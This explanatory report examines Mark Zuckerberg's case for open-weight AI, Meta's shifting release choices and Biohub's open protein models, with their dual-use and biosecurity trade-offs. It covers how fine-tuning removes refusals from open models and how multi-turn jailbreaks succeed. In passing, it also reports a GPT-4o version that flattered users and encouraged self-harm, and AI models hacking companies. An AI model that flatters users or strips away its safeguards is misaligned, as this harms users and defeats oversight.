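# Mark Zuckerberg's case for open AI models and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's open biology models

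## What open release means, and how Meta and Biohub are connected

Mark Zuckerberg founded and runs Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Since 2024 he has argued that developers should release powerful AI models for anyone to download. With his wife, the paediatrician Priscilla Chan, he also funds Biohub, a non-profit research organisation that gives away AI models and data for biology. Biohub grew out of the couple's philanthropy, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI). A model that answers questions in English has different uses and users from one that designs proteins, and a company that sells advertising has different reasons for giving software away than a medical charity does. The reasons for openness may therefore not all hold in biology, and the risks may differ.

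### Weights, licences and servers

A trained AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs many examples through the model and adjusts the weights until inputs yield useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. That is why developers must choose whether to share or guard them, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in a July 2024 report on models with widely available weights.

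Many developers offer a hosted model, keeping the weights on their own servers and letting users send requests through a website or a programming interface. In an open-weights release, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. A developer can also give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages and check for problems before each one. Some models are both hosted and published. Biohub lets scientists download its protein models or run them on its servers. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the page that accompanies the code, describes filters on those servers that restrict work with controlled pathogens and toxins. The server filters don't apply to copies that people download and run themselves.

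"Open source" requires more than open weights. The term comes from software, where it means that anyone may use, study, change and share a program for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, has extended it to AI, and ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* reproduces the same four freedoms from version 1.0. Besides the weights, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the software that trained the system and all the training data that the developer can legally share. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't meet the definition, because it denies the first freedom, to use the system for any purpose. Zuckerberg also calls open-weights releases "open source", so readers have to check the licence of any model he describes that way.

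### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, because it has published that model's weights and users were downloading them more than three million times a month. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Removing the weights from a website does little, because anyone with a copy can share it. NTIA observes that Mistral gave up even the option of removing the file when it published its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

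Developers usually train a language model to refuse some requests, and they add filters that screen what goes in and what comes out. A user with the weights can run the model without the filters. Removing the refusals takes a little more work. The user has to fine-tune the model, or train it further on new data, until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose, and they conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model. Developers can at most make this laborious. Altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

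After an open release, the developer also can't see how people use the model. A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and cut people off. Nobody can do this for a downloaded model. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by the policy institute IISD, describes misuse of open-weight models as harder to prevent and trace. But privacy from the developer is a good part of open models' appeal. A hospital can run one on patient records without sending them to anyone. Open release also helps outside researchers, who could do safety research on a system close to the frontier without asking its maker after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

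Hosted models are still not safe. Users get around their refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and researchers have removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services that developers offer. A model's size also affects how easily it can be taken down. Very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal order can be directed. This is harder with small models, and Biohub's protein models are small compared with the leading chatbots. ESMC 6B, part of its 2026 release, has six billion weights.

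### Marginal risk and dual use

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose a framework for assessing the marginal risk of a release, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools and information already allow. A model that recites instructions people can already find with a search engine adds little risk. NTIA adopted this approach and made the comparison explicit. In its report, a risk counts as marginal only if it exceeds the risks from closed models, from search engines and less capable AI tools, and from open models already in circulation.

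People who disagree about openness can agree on this test. Meta asked NTIA to apply it, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also told the agency that marginal risk was important to consider. The disagreement is over what the measurements show. For the gravest harms, there was little evidence to debate in 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues found the existing research insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks or bioweapons.

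As NTIA concedes, the evidence the test needs to justify withholding weights may also arrive only after someone has released them, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. Each open model also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, which then looks like a small addition. Together, these small additions can create a total risk that nobody would have accepted in one step. NTIA does warn that the existence of equally unsafe systems is no reason to distribute another. But its report offers little guidance on smaller biology models such as ESMC 6B, because its definition of the models that concern it excludes those with fewer than ten billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights).

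Biologists use the term dual use for a related difficulty, which is that the same knowledge or tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) applies this worry to AI tools that learn from biological data. The beneficial and harmful uses can be very similar. Fortune (2024) described how researchers would give the protein model ESM3 a protein's function and other attributes, including its toxicity to humans, and get back the DNA formula for making it. A drug designer would ask for a protein that isn't toxic, but someone who wanted to poison people could use the same attribute to ask for one that is.

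### Language models and biological models

A general language model, such as Meta's Llama, takes in text and produces text, so anyone who can type can use one. Because a request usually reveals something about what the user wants, the developer can train the model to refuse some requests.

A biological model learns mainly from biological data, and its inputs and outputs look quite different. A protein, for example, is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. During training, a protein language model fills in hidden letters in these strings. Evolution tends to preserve proteins that work, so, as Biohub (2026) explains, the patterns across billions of sequences carry information about the physical rules by which proteins fold and function. One example input in the code for ESMC is green fluorescent protein, the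 molecule that makes certain jellyfish glow, whose string starts MSKGEELFTG. ESMC outputs scores for the amino acids that might stand at each position, along with a numerical description of the whole protein that other programs can use. One such program, ESMFold2, turns the description into a three-dimensional structure.

Models of cells work at a larger scale. VariantFormer, which Biohub (2025) announced for its "virtual cells platform", takes one person's genetic variants and predicts how active the genes are in a particular tissue. A liver and a brain contain practically the same genes but use them differently, so a variant that has no effect in one may matter in the other.

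Users can't converse with either of these models. An amino acid sequence doesn't show what the user intends to do with it, so there is no refusal behavior for developers to train in or for users to train away. Any protection in a downloaded protein model must come largely from gaps in what it learned. Using the output also takes some expertise, and making a designed protein takes a laboratory. Not all of Biohub's models are like this, since it also offers rBio, a language model that reasons about biology in conversation.

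### Meta, CZI and Biohub

Zuckerberg has unusually firm control of Meta for a company of its size. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), he controls a majority of the votes, which makes Meta a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and exempts it from the requirement to have a mostly independent board, though it has one. Meta took in $201 billion in 2025 and says its business model is advertising. Zuckerberg therefore has the final say on whether Meta publishes a model or keeps it closed, and he has done both, but he is deciding for a business with other shareholders.

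CZI dates from 1 December 2015, when Zuckerberg announced that he would direct substantially all of his Facebook shares to good causes during his lifetime. According to the securities filing quoted in Inverse's *Mark Zuckerberg Will Put 99 Percent of His Facebook Stock*, he would do this through Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, LLC, a limited liability company rather than a charity, whose remit includes public advocacy. The couple set out the plan in a letter to their newborn daughter. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Annual Letters* list four initial aims: curing disease, personalised learning, connecting people and building strong communities. The money behind the open biology models therefore comes from Zuckerberg's Meta shares, though Meta has no part in running CZI.

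The names have changed since then, sometimes confusingly. Biohub's *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology* dates the launch of CZI to 2016, the year Biohub elsewhere gives for its own founding. Before November 2025, CZI's scientific work had several names. CZ Science was the programme, and Chan Zuckerberg Biohub San Francisco was an institute. CZI then set up more institutes on the San Francisco model, according to CZ Biohub Network's *About the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub Network*. On 6 November 2025, CZI united its science teams in a single organisation called Biohub. Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025) presented this as a new focus for the couple's philanthropy as a whole, which had long been known for funding education and housing.

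CZI still exists. Biohub's *Join us in our mission* lists it as one of four legal bodies behind the Biohub name, supplying strategy, money and operational support. Another is Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, Inc., a non-profit medical research organisation. Strictly speaking, a model from before the change, such as rBio, is a CZI model, and ESMFold2 is a Biohub one. Biohub's staff do not always keep to this distinction, and their profile of the organisation's head of science places him at CZI.

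### The ESM models

That head of science is Alex Rives, and his career is the most direct link between Meta's AI research and Biohub's. According to Biohub's page *Alex Rives*, he started and led the Evolutionary Scale Modeling (ESM) project at Meta's fundamental AI research lab. EvolutionaryScale (2024), the start-up he later co-founded, dates the first model, ESM1, to 2019. Rives and his colleagues trained it on 250 million protein sequences, according to the review *Generative models for protein sequence modeling*, and the code went into Facebook's public research repository. Later versions predicted the effects of mutations and captured finer details of structure. Late in 2022 Meta published ESMFold, a structure predictor, and an atlas of more than 600 million proteins produced with it. AI News reported at the time that Meta had released both the model and the atlas.

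Meta then gave up the project. The Decoder's *Meta abandons protein-folding AI project, focusing on commercial generative AI instead* cites a Financial Times report that the company closed ESMFold and laid off about a dozen researchers in the spring of 2023. EvolutionaryScale says its founding team "left Meta in April 2023", which is consistent with the reported date but doesn't mention layoffs.

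The team founded EvolutionaryScale that July and publicly announced it on 25 June 2024, along with a new model, ESM3, and more than $142 million from investors. The release terms were more restrictive than before. EvolutionaryScale published weights only for a small version of ESM3, and only for non-commercial use, so even that version was not open source in the strict sense. Customers could use the full ESM3 family through Amazon's cloud.

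The EvolutionaryScale team's move to Biohub came with the reorganisation of November 2025. Biohub announced that the team would join it but did not mention a purchase. *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction*, from the start-up's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, named CZI as the other party, and Axios reported that CZI had bought the company for an undisclosed price. CZI, the philanthropy of Meta's chief executive, made the purchase two and a half years after these researchers left Meta.

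In May 2026 the team released ESMC and ESMFold2 under the permissive MIT licence, and Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* noted that commercial users face no restrictions. ESM models had moved from a public repository at Meta to restricted terms at EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, and then to free terms at Biohub, a charity, all under the same scientific leader. The most likely reason is money, since investors expect a start-up to earn something from its best models and nobody expects that of Biohub. EvolutionaryScale's scientists had also signed commitments on responsible protein design, and may also have held back the larger models for safety. If money is the main reason, the openness of these models now depends on the continued goodwill of two donors.

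## Zuckerberg's argument for open weights, and the models Meta kept closed

Meta, unlike Biohub, has shareholders who expect a return. Zuckerberg addressed this directly in his main case for openness, the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He published it in July 2024 along with the weights of Llama 3.1, then the newest in Meta's family of language models.

### The 2024 essay

Zuckerberg starts his argument with the history of Linux. In the early days of high-performance computing, the big technology companies each wrote a closed version of the Unix operating system. Linux was cheaper, and anyone could alter its code. Because so many people worked on improving it, Linux eventually became more capable and more secure than the closed versions, and it now underlies most cloud computing and most phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way and predicted that Llama models would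 be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a "middling reaction" to Llama from users and in independent rankings. The analogy with Linux is also weak in one respect. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can read and correct the faulty lines, and everyone else can check the correction, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Outsiders can test an open model, fine-tune it and write better software for running it, but few could afford to retrain a large one from scratch.

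Most of the benefits Zuckerberg listed for developers concern control. They can fine-tune an open model on their own data and keep sensitive data on their own machines. No supplier can change the model they use, raise its price or alter its terms. He also said that running the largest Llama 3.1 model costs about half as much as running a closed model such as GPT-4o.

Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* traces Meta's own interest in open models to its experience with Apple. Meta reaches many of its users through iPhones, and Zuckerberg complained that Apple's fees and rules had kept it from building products it wanted to build. He didn't want to depend on a rival again for AI, so Meta needed Llama to become a standard that other companies' tools and chips would support. Entrepreneur reports that he thought the models had to stay open "generation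 after generation" for this to happen. Giving them away would cost Meta little, because competitors would soon match any single model and Meta, unlike OpenAI, didn't make its money by selling access to models.

On safety, Zuckerberg separates unintentional from intentional harm. Unintentional harm includes bad medical advice and, in more speculative scenarios, a model that pursues a goal in a way that harms humanity. He argues that open models should be safer in this respect because many more people can examine them. For intentional harm, he in effect applies the marginal-risk test with a search engine as the baseline. He proposes comparing the help a model gives with what someone could quickly find through Google, since the models are trained on information that is already on the internet.

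He admits that the comparison may stop working, because individuals might one day use AI to devise harms that no search would turn up. Zuckerberg would then rely on large actors to check small ones, as Meta's own systems catch fraudsters who have weaker AI. If everyone has similar models, governments and big institutions will still have more computing power to run them on. This approach is plausible for spam or fraud, where the defender can tolerate missing some attempts. It is much less reassuring where one success does irreversible damage, because extra computing power helps only if the defender can turn it into protection in time.

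In the essay, Zuckerberg also responded to the worry that open release hands American technology to China. He thought a determined state would steal closed models anyway, so closing them would mainly disadvantage the United States and its allies.

Llama was not open source in the strict sense. Entrepreneur notes that the Open Source Initiative objected to Llama 2's licence in July 2023. The licence prohibited certain uses and required the largest companies to ask Meta for permission. These limits would not have affected most developers, but they gave Meta some control over who could build on its models, which is the kind of power Zuckerberg resented in Apple.

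### Muse Spark stays closed

A year later, Zuckerberg was more cautious. In a July 2025 letter, he set Meta the goal of "personal superintelligence", an AI more capable than humans that would serve each user's own aims. He added that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a possible sign that Meta would scale back its open releases.

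Meta was rebuilding its AI work at the time. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, critics had alleged that the training data for Llama 4 contained answers to the tests used to rank it. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and made its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer. The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, but Meta did not release its weights. Ars Technica reported that Zuckerberg promised the Muse family would later include "new open source models".

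The decision worried developers who had built projects on Llama. Open weights let them keep the copies they had but did not entitle them to future models, and Meta was no longer offering an open successor.

Wang said Meta kept the model closed because early tests had raised concerns about biological risk. PulseAugur's *Meta keeps Muse Spark AI closed due to safety concerns*, an automated news summary, likewise gives possible chemical and biological misuse as the reason. Meta published its evidence on 28 April in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. It rated the model without safeguards "high risk" for chemistry and biology, which under Meta's rules means the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophic attack. Meta's testers could not rule out such a contribution, which is a weaker finding than showing that the model could make one. Meta lowered the rating to "moderate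 or lower" with safeguards in place and put the model into its Meta AI assistant.

Most of those safeguards depend on Meta's servers. Meta lists refusals of dangerous requests, a system for detecting and deterring people who persist in misuse, and long-term monitoring for possible attackers. The detection system and the monitoring don't work on downloaded copies, and users can fine-tune the refusals away. Meta also filtered the data it used for the first stage of training, and that protection would remain after a release, at least until someone trained the model on the missing material.

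The refusal scores have the same limitation. Muse Spark scored 98.0 on BioTIER, a test of refusals in biology, compared with 75.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta ran this test on the deployed system, so the result includes protections that a downloaded copy would lack. On a broader test of prohibited content, automated attacks that adapted over several turns succeeded against the model 44.6 percent of the time. In July, Meta reported a rate of 0.5 percent for version 1.1 on its own variant of that test.

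### A comparison with models already released

Meta's scorecard has some evidence on the marginal risk of publishing Muse Spark. The company tested Muse Spark and three open models, identified only as A, B and C, on the obstacles that usually stop people from carrying out an attack. On biological threats, model A scored 56.3, Muse Spark 50.0, and the other two 25.0 and 29.0.

By this measure, publishing Muse Spark would have added little biological risk, because people could already download a somewhat stronger model. On chemical threats, Muse Spark scored higher than model A, 66.7 to 53.3, so publishing it would have added more risk there. The two tied at 92.0 on operational execution. A single summary score can hide differences that matter to an attacker, and the six-point gap in biology is not large, but if marginal risk is the only test, the comparison does not support biology as a reason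 for keeping Muse Spark closed.

Meta was using a different test. Its threshold concerns what a model could contribute to an attack, so a model can cross it even if an equally capable one is already in circulation. That is defensible, because another source of help may still make an attack easier and someone has to stop adding to the supply. But if Muse Spark needed monitoring and account checks to be acceptable, model A is the more worrying result, because it had a higher biological score and was available to people whom nobody could monitor.

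### Balance of power

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published a second, much longer essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He now treats openness as part of a general theory of how society can live with superintelligence. He argues that no single AI could be benevolent to everyone, because people disagree about what is good. In his view, safety has to come from a balance of power in which people and institutions with competing interests check one another, so superintelligence should go to as many people as possible.

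He argues that if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he thinks, justice would be fairer than it is now, when one side often has more money and better counsel. Similarly, he argues, one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost any system, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to find and repair the weaknesses. He mentions that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident.

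Equal skill helps in the example of the lawyers because they are evenly matched opponents in front of a judge. A contest between hackers and defenders has no judge, and it is even only if defenders can install repairs as fast as attackers find flaws. Zuckerberg partly concedes that giving everyone access at the same time is not enough. He proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can strengthen critical systems early, and he writes that defenders must always have more power and resources than attackers.

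Neither thought experiment requires open weights. A company could provide everyone with a superintelligent lawyer from its own servers, and Zuckerberg mostly plans for Meta to work this way, with free versions for billions of people, an auction for those who want more computing power, and a private mode that even Meta could not look into. Open weights add protection against the company itself, which could otherwise change the model or cut people off. That protection matters a good deal in a theory about balance of power, but Zuckerberg gives it less space in the essay than access in general. He does call open source an important force against centralisation, and he opposes restrictions on open models, including foreign ones. He cites Biohub's models as an example of shared scientific progress, and treats biological and chemical risk separately, with less confidence about the odds.

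Zuckerberg accepts that his argument applies to his own position. He does not think anyone should decide alone, so Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. This is a real but limited change from leaving the decision to the chief executive, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who opposed him.

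Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, rejected the whole approach. He pointed to at least three occasions when AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies (Fortune, 2026). He asked why Meta thought it or anyone else could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", and called on governments to pause advanced AI development.

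Zuckerberg replies in the essay that many AI agents, working for different people and built by different companies, should compete with and check each other. He recognises the danger that a system able to improve itself could outgrow the rest, so he wants several companies to build such systems at about the same time, while using most of their computing power for people's own goals. If a self-improving system showed signs of harmful behaviour, he says, the companies should coordinate and adjust. He also expects the market to help, because people won't entrust their affairs to agents that act against them. He reasons that by the time billions of people entrust their affairs to agents, companies will have solved the problem of aligning agents with their users.

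This last step is weak. People adopt products whose flaws they can't see, and many used the flattering version of GPT-4o before OpenAI withdrew it. Competing agents would be a useful check if they failed in different ways, but companies train them by similar methods on much the same data. Aguirre asks whether anybody can control even one such system, and Zuckerberg answers mostly by describing a world with many. His case against the alternatives is stronger. If a few companies or governments keep the strongest systems for themselves, everyone else has to trust them, and somebody would have to enforce a pause.

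### Meta returns to open weights

In the essay, Zuckerberg promised only to resume releasing "some open source models soon". Meta released the first, Muse Glimmer, the same day. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. Meta trained them to imitate the larger Muse Spark and licensed them under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and is far more permissive than Llama's licence.

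Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces the model card, Meta's description of the model and its tests. Meta rated Glimmer "moderate or lower" for chemistry and biology. It tested the obstacles attackers would face, as it had for Muse Spark, and compared Glimmer's scientific knowledge with that of other open models. Glimmer was about as capable as models of its size and weaker than larger ones, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Meta therefore thought Glimmer unlikely to enable new threats. The table compares these results with those Meta published for Muse Spark in April. Meta may not have run the two sets of tests under identical conditions, so small differences mean little.

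| Test (percent correct) | Muse Spark, hosted | Kimi K3, open | Muse Glimmer, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 49.7 | 48.0 | 37.0 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 52.3 |
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 54.4 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 88.4 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP-Chem) | 85.6 | 84.2 | 75.2 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 87.3 | 81.9 | 80.2 |

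Kimi K3 beats Muse Spark on three of the six tests. So within about four months of Muse Spark's closed release, people could download a model with roughly the same knowledge of biology. Meta's reasoning about Glimmer is also an example of the rising baseline that NTIA warned about.

The larger release came two months later. Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 in August with closed weights and promised in the announcement to open a version later. It did so on 15 October, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at a time, but it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, so authorities who wanted to stop someone from using it could not assume it was in a commercial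 data centre.

It is hard to tell what had changed since April. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) had again put the model at "high risk" for chemistry and biology before safeguards, and some of its capabilities had grown. Its score on a test of evading DNA order screening rose from 54.1 to 63.2. Meta says it gave the open version of 1.2 extra safety training, and reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and a result within the thresholds for release. It refers readers to the model card for the figures and promises a full evaluation report "soon". The announcement does not explain how a family of models that had needed monitoring in July became safe enough to run without it in October. Extra safety training can't fully explain this unless it withstands fine-tuning by people who want to remove it.

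OpenAI had shown how a developer can test for this. Before releasing its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI rated below its own "High" threshold for biological risk. For an open release, this kind of test is more informative than measuring how often the original model refuses, because it shows what a determined user could get out of the weights.

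### When Meta sells access

One premise of the 2024 essay no longer holds, because Meta has sold outside developers access to Muse Spark through its servers since July 2026. Releasing open weights can now reduce its sales. Meta's business still differs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, also from DeepLearning.AI, points out that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, and quotes Zuckerberg criticising other companies' "very high margins". If Meta is selling access cheaply to put pressure on its rivals, it may also be willing to give some models away.

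Meta may also want data as well as money. According to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*, developers who let Meta train on their requests and the model's replies pay $0.10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input, about a twelfth of the normal price. Meta gets no such data from copies that people run at home.

The licences fit this change. The small Glimmer is free for practically any use, but Muse Spark Open comes with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", which let "many developers" use it free of charge, so it is an open-weights model, not an open-source one. Meta also published it only after moving on to newer models. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta considers it less capable than Muse Wonder, which came out earlier the same week. Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports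 that Meta would not say whether it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, which had appeared at the start of September.

Holding back the newest model gives Meta time to find dangers before a release it can't reverse. It also gives Meta something to sell, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason matters more to the company. A developer who wants Meta's best model has to rent it from Meta, and so depends on a supplier in the way Zuckerberg warned developers about in 2024.

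## What Biohub releases, why, and with what safeguards

Biohub gives away all three sizes of ESMC, its newest protein language model. Its founders started by sharing data, years before they had a protein model.

### Shared data on cells

In No Priors' *Biohub* (2026), a podcast interview with Chan, Zuckerberg and Rives, the founders recalled asking scientists why curing all disease within the century seemed impossible. The scientists complained that laboratories worked in isolation and that good software often sat on one junior researcher's computer and vanished when that person left. CZI's first call for grant applications was for single-cell sequencing, which measures the RNA in individual cells to show which genes each cell is using. It paid researchers to describe their methods so that others could copy them, then funded the Human Cell Atlas, an international effort to map all human cells.

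Scientists found it hard to label the growing amount of data, so CZI built them a simple tool, CELLxGENE (pronounced "cell by gene"). Users began to add data that CZI had not paid for, and other laboratories now contribute most of the collection. Critics dismissed the work as stamp collecting. The founders told No Priors that they had no answer until large language models showed that a computer could make sense of data on this scale. Developers now train many models of gene activity on CELLxGENE.

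This is good evidence for Zuckerberg's claim that outsiders improve what they can freely use. But the outsiders improved a dataset, which any laboratory can extend with its own measurements, so the evidence supports open data more directly than open weights.

Biohub's cell models include VariantFormer and rBio. Biohub also offers demonstrations of several imaging models. Cytoland, for example, generates a picture of a cell as it would look with its nucleus and membrane stained. DynaCLR lets researchers compare cells and see which ones are infected.

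### How ESMC and ESMFold2 work

The main parts of the 27 May 2026 release were the protein language model ESMC, the structure predictor ESMFold2 and a map of known proteins called the ESM Atlas.

ESMC learned from about 2.8 billion protein sequences by filling in hidden letters, a task that Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* compares to completing "To __ or not to __". When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one may spoil the fit unless the other changes too, so across many related proteins the two tend to change together. A model that predicts hidden letters well has to pick up these pairs, which carry information about the protein's shape even though the model was never given any shapes. Biohub tests for this by using ESMC's internal numbers to predict which amino acids touch. The predictions improved steadily with more computing power in training, and the smallest ESMC, with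 300 million weights, performs about as well as an ESM2 model with 650 million.

The sequences came from the databases UniRef, MGnify and the Joint Genome Institute's collection, according to Biohub's model card, *ESMC*. Many are metagenomic, meaning that researchers sequenced DNA directly from samples such as soil or seawater without first growing the organisms in them. Biohub grouped sequences that were at least 70 percent identical so that heavily studied protein families would not dominate. For the first million training steps, 64 percent of the data was metagenomic. Biohub cut this to 37.5 percent for the last 500,000 steps and let the model process up to 2,048 amino acids at a time instead of 512.

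ESMFold2 starts from ESMC's numerical description of a protein. Biohub kept ESMC's weights fixed and trained a second network on top of it, using experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank and structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. The second network is a diffusion model, which starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step towards an arrangement that fits the description. According to Biohub's *ESMFold2*, the model outputs a position for every atom and estimates how reliable the prediction is. It also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules.

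Many structure predictors need a set of related proteins lined up against the target protein. ESMFold2 can use such a set but can also work without one, which makes it roughly ten times faster. Biohub used this speed to predict 1.1 billion structures for the ESM Atlas, which covers 6.8 billion sequences and places proteins near each other if ESMC represents them similarly. Sal Candido, a Biohub vice president, gave an example in *Behind the Model*, an interview published by the laboratory software company Benchling. Scientists had linked the protein TMEM65 to mitochondrial disease without knowing what it did. In the Atlas it resembled proteins that carry ions across membranes, and recent experiments have confirmed that it exchanges sodium for calcium.

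Sergey Ovchinnikov, a computational biologist at MIT, told Scientific American that the Atlas supplements the AlphaFold database rather than replacing it. He found ESMFold2's predictions of interacting proteins impressive but not very surprising. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery spin-off from Google DeepMind, had already made large gains with a proprietary model, and some open models that Biohub had not directly compared with its own also did well. The release is therefore a smaller scientific advance than Biohub's announcement suggests, but it also adds less risk, because people could already download tools with similar abilities.

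### The binder experiment

Many medicines work by attaching to one particular protein in the body. Biohub tested whether its models could design proteins that do this, called binders. ESMFold2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, so the researchers used it to search for sequences whose predicted structure would attach to a chosen target. Rives told No Priors that the team could select from hundreds of thousands of computer searches, make 96 proteins (the number that fits on a standard laboratory plate), and test them in one short round.

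Biohub chose five targets that matter in cancer and immunology: EGFR, PDGFRβ, PD-L1, CTLA-4 and CD45. It reports that 36–88 percent of minibinders (small, compact proteins) and 15–29 percent of antibody-derived designs bound their targets in the laboratory. Cancer cells use PD-L1 to escape the immune system, and the binders designed against it restored signalling in immune cells called T cells. The successful designs had little in common with sequences in public databases, so the model was probably not just retrieving known binders.

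These are high rates for a first round of testing, but a binder is still far from being a drug. So far, Biohub has greatly accelerated an early stage that accounts for a small share of a drug's cost. One of the No Priors interviewers estimated that finding the molecule and doing the preclinical work takes about $50 million of the $1.5 billion that a typical drug costs. Most of the money and time goes into clinical trials, where drugs often fail because they are toxic or the body handles them badly. Rives expects later models to predict some of these failures.

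Rives also stressed that the team built a general model of proteins, not one designed for antibodies, and that the ability to design binders emerged from it. This makes the model harder to assess before release, because a list of what its developers trained it to do may not cover everything it can do.

### What Biohub published

Biohub released the code and weights for ESMC and ESMFold2 under the MIT licence. It also released the Atlas data, the binder design system and tools that break ESMC's internal description into about 16,000 features, each with a plain-language label written by AI agents. Another release, *ESMC-6B-step500k*, is a copy of the model from partway through training, which other researchers can use to check the results. Biohub identifies the databases its training sequences come from, but does not list the assembled training set among its releases. A strict definition of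 "open source" would require releasing that set too, as far as Biohub legally can.

The largest ESMC had been closed until then. Candido told Benchling that the team built ESMC about a year and a half before the release, and the weights are labeled December 2024. Phylo (2026), a company that offers the model in its own software, announced it as "fully open for the first time". The team moved from a start-up to a charity about halfway through this period, which probably explains why the terms changed. But rival models had also improved by 2026, so publishing ESMC then added less risk than it would have in 2024.

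### The Virtual Biology Initiative

Zuckerberg told No Priors that biological models are smaller than language models because there is less data to train them on. A language model can get much of the text it needs from the internet, but much of the data needed to model the cell does not exist, and no supplier can produce it until scientists invent the necessary measurement methods.

On 29 April 2026, Biohub (2026) committed $500 million over five years to the Virtual Biology Initiative, which aims to collect enough data for a model that predicts how cells behave. Of this, $400 million is for Biohub's own work on measuring, imaging and engineering cells, and $100 million is for researchers elsewhere. Biohub promised to make the data it generates open and free.

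In October the total rose to $1.8 billion, according to Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026). The US Department of Energy will contribute more than $500 million over five years, and Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta will together invest $300 million. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) accounts for about another $500 million, but the government had already spent that money. NIH will contribute datasets from that earlier work, and Biohub will help standardise them for training AI. The new commitments therefore come to about $1.3 billion, including laboratory work and computing.

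Anyone can train a model on open data without publishing the model. Isomorphic Labs keeps its best structure predictor private and can still use the new data, as can its competitors. Companies may be willing to pay for the data because they all need the measurements, none can produce enough alone, and each can still compete on what it builds.

### Why Biohub gives its work away

The No Priors interviewers asked why a charity should do this work rather than a start-up. Zuckerberg thought Biohub could perhaps have been a business, but said "we'll have a bigger impact by getting this in more scientist hands quicker". He expected tools this complicated to take 10 to 15 years to develop, and found it simpler not to think about how each one would make money. He said Biohub expects to speed up the scientists who will cure diseases, not to cure them itself.

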